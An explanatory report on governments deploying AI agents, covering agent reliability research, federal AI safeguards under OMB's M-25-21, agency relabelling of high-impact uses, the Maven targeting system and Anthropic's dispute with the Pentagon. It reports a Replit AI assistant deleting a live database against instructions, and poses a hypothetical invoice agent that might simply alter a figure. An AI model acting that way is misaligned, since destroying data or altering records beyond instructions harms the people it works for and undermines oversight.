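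In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, a senior official at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services while the budget proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in court. It also reported that the government had carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies answer the Ombudsman.

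That June the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, which comes to A$3,800 each on average. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Michigan's most lasting change is probably the 2022 ruling in *Bauserman*, under which the state may have to pay damages as well as refunds when it takes people's money without a fair process. Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who had exposed the flaws in MiDAS, became head of the unemployment agency in 2019.

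The Dutch tax authority says it deleted its data on dual nationality by mid-2020, and the regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021 for using the data. The government kept using profiling. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry warned that year that the same thing could happen again. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to look for fraud and crime.

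## Why governments are deploying AI agents, 2023 to 2026

The programs behind Robodebt and MiDAS followed only rules that programmers had written in advance. They made the same mistake every time, and anyone who read the averaging rule could see the fault. An AI agent has no such rule to read, because it is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software tools that let it open files and search and change records.

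Suppose a supply office gives an agent the job of checking a contractor's invoices:

1. An official describes the task in ordinary words and gives the agent access to a mailbox, the contract files and a payments spreadsheet.
2. The model generates a first command to one of the tools, for example to open the newest invoice.
3. The software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model receives along with everything that came before.
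4. The model generates another command based on that result. If the invoice lists 40 pumps and the contract lists 30, the agent might search the mailbox for a later change to the order, or it might simply alter the figure.
5. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the job is done or reaches a limit on time or cost.

A chatbot would answer a question and leave the official to act on the answer. A scripted bot does act, but in an order that a programmer fixed, and it may fail if an invoice arrives in an unfamiliar layout. Step 4 makes an agent more useful than either, but also harder to trust, because nobody has written down what it should do about the ten extra pumps.

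### Why an agent is hard to validate

DHS could specify what it wanted from its radiation monitors in a few numbers and test the monitors by driving trucks past them. But an AI agent may be used for tasks as different as checking invoices and drafting letters, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about the other. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting and music notation. Seventeen could edit Python code without loss, but the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, met the paper's standard for delegated work in only 11 fields.

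Their method also shows how errors build up. They gave a model an instruction and then its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 out of 100 after one round trip and 80.9 after ten. If every round trip had cut the score by the same percentage as the first, it would have ended at about 72. The average model lost about half the content.

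A short trial would have misled a buyer. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after one round trip, but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten. Four of the models scored about six points lower on average when they could use tools, as an agent does, though the researchers used only a basic set-up. Newer models have replaced these and probably do better. *DocOps* (2026), published three months later, found that agents still almost never succeeded at long, complicated spreadsheet jobs. They made single edits correctly but lost track of the whole document, and they accepted results that looked right without checking the calculations.

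A model can score high on easy questions and still answer them inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four on each version of a question, and those five averaged 85.8%.

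If the errors had fallen at random, that average would have been about 60%. It was higher because models often fail the same question repeatedly, and a test can find errors like that. Across all 18 models, these repeated failures made up only about half of the shortfall. The other half came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Small differences between models also grew with more tries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind over 16 tries.

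These figures are not error rates for agents, because the test used single questions and the researchers kept only those that some model had already got wrong. People answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. But almost three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters to any office that receives scanned forms.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed a measure of consistency for agents. If an agent succeeds at a task a share *p* of the time, its consistency on that task is:

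(2*p* − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues score AI agents on consistency. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while one that has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task scores 0. Both succeed half of the time on average, but an office can use the first by not giving it the tasks it fails. They tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. They score the severity of failures separately, because an average counts a badly formatted date and a deleted database equally. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database, against its instructions.

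Finally, AI models change quickly. Kelly's team finished writing its questions in late July 2026 and published in November. Of the 18 models it tested, 16 came out after the questions were finished. Google had withdrawn one of the models the team used while writing and was sending requests for it to a successor. The vendor of a model rented over the internet can replace it overnight, unlike the manufacturer of a radiation monitor, so an agency can end up with test results for a product it no longer uses.

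### What agencies have deployed

In their 2025 inventories, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies compile these lists themselves, and some included ordinary statistical software. Of the projects whose stage was known, nearly 60% were pilots or had not started. Brookings gives no separate figure for AI agents, and the Pentagon does not have to report its uses.

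Many of the best-known tools are chatbots. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a department-wide portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The State Department has its own chatbot, which an official there estimated saves people about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

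The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys and delivers supplies for the American military. In September 2026, its chief information officer said that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running on their own (Konkel, 2026, *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*).

Many of the Defense Logistics Agency's 200 agents are probably scripted bots. The agency built its first unattended bots in 2018, and *DLA Land and Maritime embraces Digital Business Transformation* (Han, 2024) quotes the programme's manager as saying that they "have an IQ of zero". By about 2022 the agency had more than 120 and was building about 40 a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA Uses Bots to Automate Processes, Plans to Boost Bot Development*. At that rate it would have reached 200 around 2024 without using any AI. In the agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (March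 2026), Adarryl Roberts still described a "digital employee" as a future development. The agency may have added language models to some of its bots since then, but it would have had to move very fast to have 200 true agents by September.

The difference matters because DLA can test a script fairly well. At one of its branches, staff who know the work map each process, write a bot for it and test the bot under many conditions before using it. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) reports that the branch's bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or about 14 minutes a record. The testers work for the agency, so their testing is not independent validation, but it is more than TSA did before it put its portals in airports.

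Elsewhere, it is hard to tell plans from deployments. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command is expanding its use of agents on military networks and that one of its task forces has "mapped out" an entire protection team made up of them. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that the British government had chosen it to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant would guide job seekers through public services as well as answer questions. The clearest official claims to be using true agents date from 2026, so any first date of use is approximate.

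### Staff cuts and orders to hurry

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government after cuts to staff and contractors. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wanted agents to do the work and report back.

Rojas also said that agents should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only where an agency has analysed its networks, walled off its sensitive systems and adopted a good framework for managing risk. He wanted national regulation of AI as well. But network analysis and continuous monitoring also take skilled people, and an agency that has lost the staff to approve an agent's work may not have the staff to monitor it. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop.

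The cuts probably also removed some of the people who could have tested the agents. The Biden administration began a drive to hire AI specialists in late 2023. Many of them were still on probation when the Trump administration shrank the workforce in 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many left, but found only 160 advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

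Military agencies also have orders to move quickly. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda of 9 January 2026 and a speech Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave three days later. One memorandum is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy begins with President Trump's policy of American "dominance" in AI. Each military service, regional command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the strategy's seven lead projects. The leaders of the lead projects had to demonstrate progress every month from July, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

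Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. "Alignment" here could mean AI systems doing what their users intend or offices agreeing with one another. He also said that the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", and he set up a team that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

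American officials have a serious reason for this. They expect rivals, above all China, to put AI into their armed forces, and a military that falls behind may lose lives as a result. But Hegseth was weighing that risk against the risk of using flawed AI, and the testing that his team can now waive is one of the main ways to estimate the second risk. The monthly demonstrations also favour results that a commander can show quickly, such as how many people use a tool, over evidence that its output is correct.

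Officials at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) feel the same pressure in a milder form. The agency reports that one of them, Howard, said it "could become irrelevant" if it ignored AI, and that a colleague said agentic AI had proved its worth. DiMaggio and Powell would probably have recognised this fear of being left behind. Roberts advised people not to "wait for perfect", but Mahoney (2026) reports in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* that he also thought AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and should support human decisions rather than make them.

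Price has not been an obstacle. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that offered their models to agencies for about a dollar or less per agency. Budget committees have little reason to question a one-dollar purchase. Tampa's police also got their face recognition software free. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed larger agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four AI companies.

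Prices may not stay low. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes proposals to charge the Army about $300,000 a year per vehicle to license AI targeting software, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army was able to refuse because it had not yet built its vehicles around the product. An agency that has handed work to a supplier's AI agents and let go the staff who did it will find it harder to refuse.

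### What the auditors found in 2026

GAO's April 2026 report examined 13 AI acquisitions and 44 related contracts and agreements at four agencies, signed between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO describes none of the 13 as an agent. It chose them for variety, so the sample cannot show how common each problem is. But the offices that bought these systems will buy agents too, often through the same contracts.

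Vendors drove some of the adoption. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not requested. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but their contracts may have no terms on AI, and so no protection if the model becomes less reliable over time.

Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they were short of technical experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a team buying software to speed up veterans' benefit claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a supplier. Better criteria might not have been enough, because well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist yet, according to officials at NIST.

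The clearest case of pressure overriding testing was at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which wanted generative AI to help local communities draft plans for limiting the damage from future disasters. Officials could not write a new contract and still meet key deadlines, so they used an existing one that did not let them require the supplier to test and improve the tool after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

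FEMA did notice faults in another tool, which assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images. Staff found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of home, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another year before retiring this tool as well.

None of the four agencies required staff to record what they learned from buying AI. VA dropped a program that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because the improvement did not justify the cost, and it did not write down the lessons for its other suicide prevention projects. The problem predates AI, since DHS reviewed its failed radiation monitors only after management ordered it to. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start keeping such records.

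GAO also found a better practice at GSA, which runs the same set of tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. Repeated testing suits a changing product better than a single trial before purchase, but a test on general tasks cannot show how an agent will handle a particular office's invoices.

### Maven and the school in Minab

GAO's sample included Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses image recognition to find possible targets in overhead images for people to assess. Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries that the contracts did not specify. The programme has since added performance measures and now tries several suppliers on small contracts before making larger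 commitments.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used a version of Maven made by the software company Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

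The cause of the strike has not been established, though the strike itself and the deaths have. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time, although Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

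If people did make each final decision, Maven was not an AI agent in the sense used for the office examples, but its speed makes it relevant. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. People could still have reviewed them carefully, because planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war and many reviewers can work at once. At an hour per target, 84 people each working a 12-hour shift could have reviewed all thousand.

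More reviewers would not have helped if they had checked the target against the same outdated record, because they would have approved it too. The security contractor in Detroit made a similar mistake when she picked out Robert Williams by comparing photographs with the same footage the software had used. Catching such a mistake takes new information, such as a recent picture of the building, and time to act on it. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, the campaign may have moved too fast for those warnings to be considered, but the Pentagon has not yet published its findings.

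### The case that governments move too slowly

Kapoor and Narayanan, who also worked on the study of agent reliability, wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how soon its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. Much government work is open-ended. For example, two experienced officials can disagree about whether a claimant's explanation is reasonable.

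Most federal AI projects had not got past the pilot stage by the end of 2025. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals, and that by then the technology is no longer innovative. Technologists told Brookings that they needed explicit permission from a supportive boss to experiment.

However, a department can deploy a tool quickly even though changing how an office works is necessarily slow. Hegseth's 30-day deadline shows how quickly leaders can demand deployment. A department can give an agent access to its records within weeks and then take years to learn when to trust it. If organisations are what limits the benefits of AI, a department that rushes will see the errors well before the benefits.

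Delay also harms the public. A veteran whose claim waits because nobody has time to search the file is worse off than one who gets a quick, correct decision. In a small test for *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), agents and three people answered 30 questions by searching a large collection of documents. The agents were more accurate than the people. They were also about twice as fast when they worked from PDF files, which they sometimes failed to read properly, and about nine times as fast when software had first converted the files into cleaner text.

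The harm from a delayed decision is much harder to see than the harm from a wrong one. Australians could take Robodebt to court because each had received a letter demanding money. People who wait an extra six months while an agency finishes its market research get no such letter, and they rarely learn that a faster method was available.

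## What has slowed government use of AI, 2024 to 2026

A rule requires US federal agencies to test some AI before they use it on the public. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, issued the first version in March 2024 under President Biden. From that December, according to Just Security, agencies had to report which of their AI systems affected people's rights or safety and apply minimum safeguards to them. They had to stop using any system they could not bring up to standard. The 2024 rule appears to be the first binding restriction to cover AI agents in federal offices.

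The Trump administration replaced the memo on 3 April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The new memo mainly aims to speed up adoption, but it keeps most of the Biden safeguards. IAPP notes that it drops the concern with biased algorithms and replaces the separate labels for rights and safety with a single one, high-impact AI. Agencies got another year to comply, until 3 April 2026.

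### What the rule requires

AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, job, loan, health or access to government services. Agencies must presume that some uses qualify, including face matching by police, screening of job applicants and fraud detection in benefit programmes. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

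- test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world;
- write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, which a colleague from outside the project reviews and a named official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the tool once it is in use;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
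- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

This comes close to requiring validation, but the tests need not be independent. The reviewer works for the same agency, and an agency that cannot examine a supplier's model may send the supplier test data and accept the results. The radiation monitors had to meet a written numerical target, but M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate and leaves each agency to decide how well its AI must perform.

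The rule does not cover national security systems or software that follows only rules written by people. The second exclusion would have exempted Robodebt's income averaging, and it exempts the Defense Logistics Agency's older scripted bots. The rule covers AI agents but has no separate provisions for them.

An agency also has three ways to keep a tool without applying every safeguard. Its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer can also certify the tool as a pilot of limited scale and duration. Finally, the agency can determine that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, because the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision.

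The determination is the easiest of these because an agency has to send it to OMB only on request, whereas it must report a waiver within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies recorded 110 determinations in their 2025 inventories, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Waivers were very rare. One covered a document search tool at Los Alamos that probably did not need a waiver, since the Energy Department had already classed it as not high-impact.

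The chief AI officer who grants waivers, certifies pilots and receives determinations is also responsible under M-25-21 for promoting AI in the agency. A careful officer can still slow adoption. The IRS's own rules include a power to override a determination.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The table draws on the answers and updated inventories in its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

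| Agency | What it reported in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; the other two had no information about appeals |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use had no completed independent review |
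| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

The VA's withdrawal of four tools, out of 94, is the best evidence that the rule changed what agencies did, since staff cannot rely on a tool that has gone back to development. The other 90 include some that help doctors read breast exams and colonoscopies.

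Relabelling is harder to judge. The Energy Department's two relabelled uses were Microsoft Copilot products, general office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These seem unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, so the new label was probably right. But relabelling evades the rule when a tool still does the work that justified its old label.

The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in late July, almost four months late, although a partial government shutdown accounts for some of the delay. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection relabelled a tool that travellers use to prove their identity by phone as not high-impact. The agency also deleted its earlier descriptions of the tool's safeguards and gave no reason. ICE now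 called its licence plate tool a pilot, which would exempt it from the safeguards, even though the tool had been in operation since September 2025. However, the department moved a TSA screening tool up to high-impact.

DHS also retired two high-impact ICE tools. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. The other used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants, and ICE had started using it in January 2026, before testing was finished. The rule may have worked in these cases, but FedScoop reports no explanation from DHS for either. Mobile Fortify, the face search app, lacked several safeguards in January. For almost four months after the deadline, the public could not tell whether ICE should have stopped using it.

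The Department of Health and Human Services listed two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* It no longer gives that label to an agentic AI system, built with Palantir, that extracts details about parents from notices on children whom border officers have separated from their families. The department reasons that the tool only extracts data and makes no decisions. That is true, but staff use its output to see which notices lack required information and need following up. If the tool wrongly records a parent's details as complete, staff might not ask for the missing ones.

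A second tool sorted reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. Its 2024 entry described recommendations on which reports to read first, but its 2025 entry does not mention them. The department may have dropped this feature or only stopped describing it.

The government's 2025 inventory listed roughly 430 high-impact AI uses, up from about 340 under the equivalent labels a year earlier. Their share of the inventory fell from about 16% to 12% because the total grew faster, so the lower share alone does not show widespread relabelling. Eight of these uses are known to have left service or gone back to development around the deadline or by July, but nobody has shown that the rule was the reason. The rule may have improved some tools that stayed in service in ways an inventory would not show, but the visible changes were mostly to labels and paperwork.

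Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. Under that test, the tool for separated families would almost certainly count.

### The hiring memo

In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, encouraged agencies to use the determination for hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), advised that AI is generally not high-impact when it screens résumés, summarises applications or recommends candidates, provided an official reviews the underlying record and makes the decision from it. Job screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so agencies have to document why their use is an exception. OPM's *Hey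 Siri, hire a federal employee* describes agencies as overly cautious and puts the average time to hire at 87 days.

Under Kupor's reasoning, human oversight alone does not exempt a tool from being classed as high-impact. If officials approve its output without checking the application, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

But an agency that follows this advice may save little time. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a full application takes ten minutes to read. An official who reads them all spends 50 hours, and the AI saves only some of the searching. An official who spends two minutes on each AI summary needs ten hours, but then the decision is based on the summary, and by OPM's test the tool needs the safeguards. Agencies want the tool to save those 40 hours, which would mean giving up the independent review that justifies the exemption.

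Human review does not always correct a computer's mistake, as the MiDAS fraud cases in Michigan showed. Will reported that an Agriculture Department official called human review "untenable", yet OPM's exemption depends on it.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), he objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision without being subject to the safeguards.

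### What auditors found

Agencies report most of the compliance data themselves, so two audits published in September 2026 are especially useful. In one, Treasury inspectors looked at five high-impact AI uses at the IRS and found testing documents for only one. IRS managers said they had checked the data for all five but had not made documentation a priority. The IRS promised to complete its impact assessments by November, seven months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

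Outsiders could not have learned this from the inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses at the IRS in June 2025, and 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

The other audit concerned the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms. The agency had signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir in January for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but left the pilot out of its inventory. The inspector general thought the tool was high-impact because it could flag loans as fraudulent. SBA managers disagreed, though fraud detection is on OMB's list. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses.

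### Do the checks only cause delay?

Critics of procedural checks argue that they hold up good tools and rarely stop bad ones. They can point to the SBA, which paused all its AI in March 2025 while it rewrote its policies. GAO (2026) found the pause still in force 13 months later, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. During the pause, the agency went ahead with a tool that could lead to fraud accusations against borrowers. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also said that existing federal policy could obstruct their use of generative AI.

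The record only partly supports the complaint about delay. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculates that the number of reported uses rose by 105% in a year. FedScoop puts the rise at nearly 70%, apparently because the two start from different counts for 2024. Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 uses to 425 mainly by listing research projects. But agencies were clearly still adopting AI, and the VA, which has the most high-impact uses, kept nearly all of the ones it had deployed.

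Much of the delay comes from rules that also apply to ordinary software, so dropping the AI safeguards would leave most of the wait in place. The officials GAO interviewed cited data privacy policy. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said the usual complaint is about slow buying and security approval. By the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

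The critics are closer to right about bad tools, at least where an agency polices itself. M-25-21 orders agencies to stop using a tool that falls short, but it sets no penalty for agencies that don't and gives the people affected no way to enforce it. Congress could block the purchase of the radiation monitors, and a federal court can enforce Detroit's settlement. In April 2026, nobody outside the agencies had comparable power over their AI except OMB, which was also pressing them to adopt it faster.

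The EU's AI Act is stronger on paper because it is a law that authorities outside the agency enforce. Before a public body first uses AI for a purpose the act calls high-risk, such as deciding who gets benefits, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. It must also assign trained staff to oversee the system and register its use. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public bodies have until 2030 to make most of their older systems comply.

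### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can sometimes set limits that a government will not set for itself. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

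Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

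The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected officials and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander cannot plan around a company that might object in the middle of a war. But it could have met that concern by buying from another company. The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, as MeriTalk explains, so it punishes the company as well as replacing it. The Pentagon reportedly kept using Claude in the Maven targeting system during the Iran war, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was an urgent security risk.

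The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one. In August the California court found that designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

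In April the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the challenge, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in an active war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

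The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now, but companies could draw opposite lessons from them. The government lost in California because it had punished a supplier for its views, but it won in Washington even though that dispute began with the same refusal.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major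 cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood on 20 November, when he wrote.

Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal limits only its own product. The Pentagon already has rival models on its portal, just as police had other sellers of facial recognition during the 2020 pauses. A supplier probably knows its model's weaknesses better than any buyer does, so its objections are worth hearing. But Hegseth's contract term removes the supplier's right to act on them, and the label shows other companies that they may be penalized for insisting on that right.
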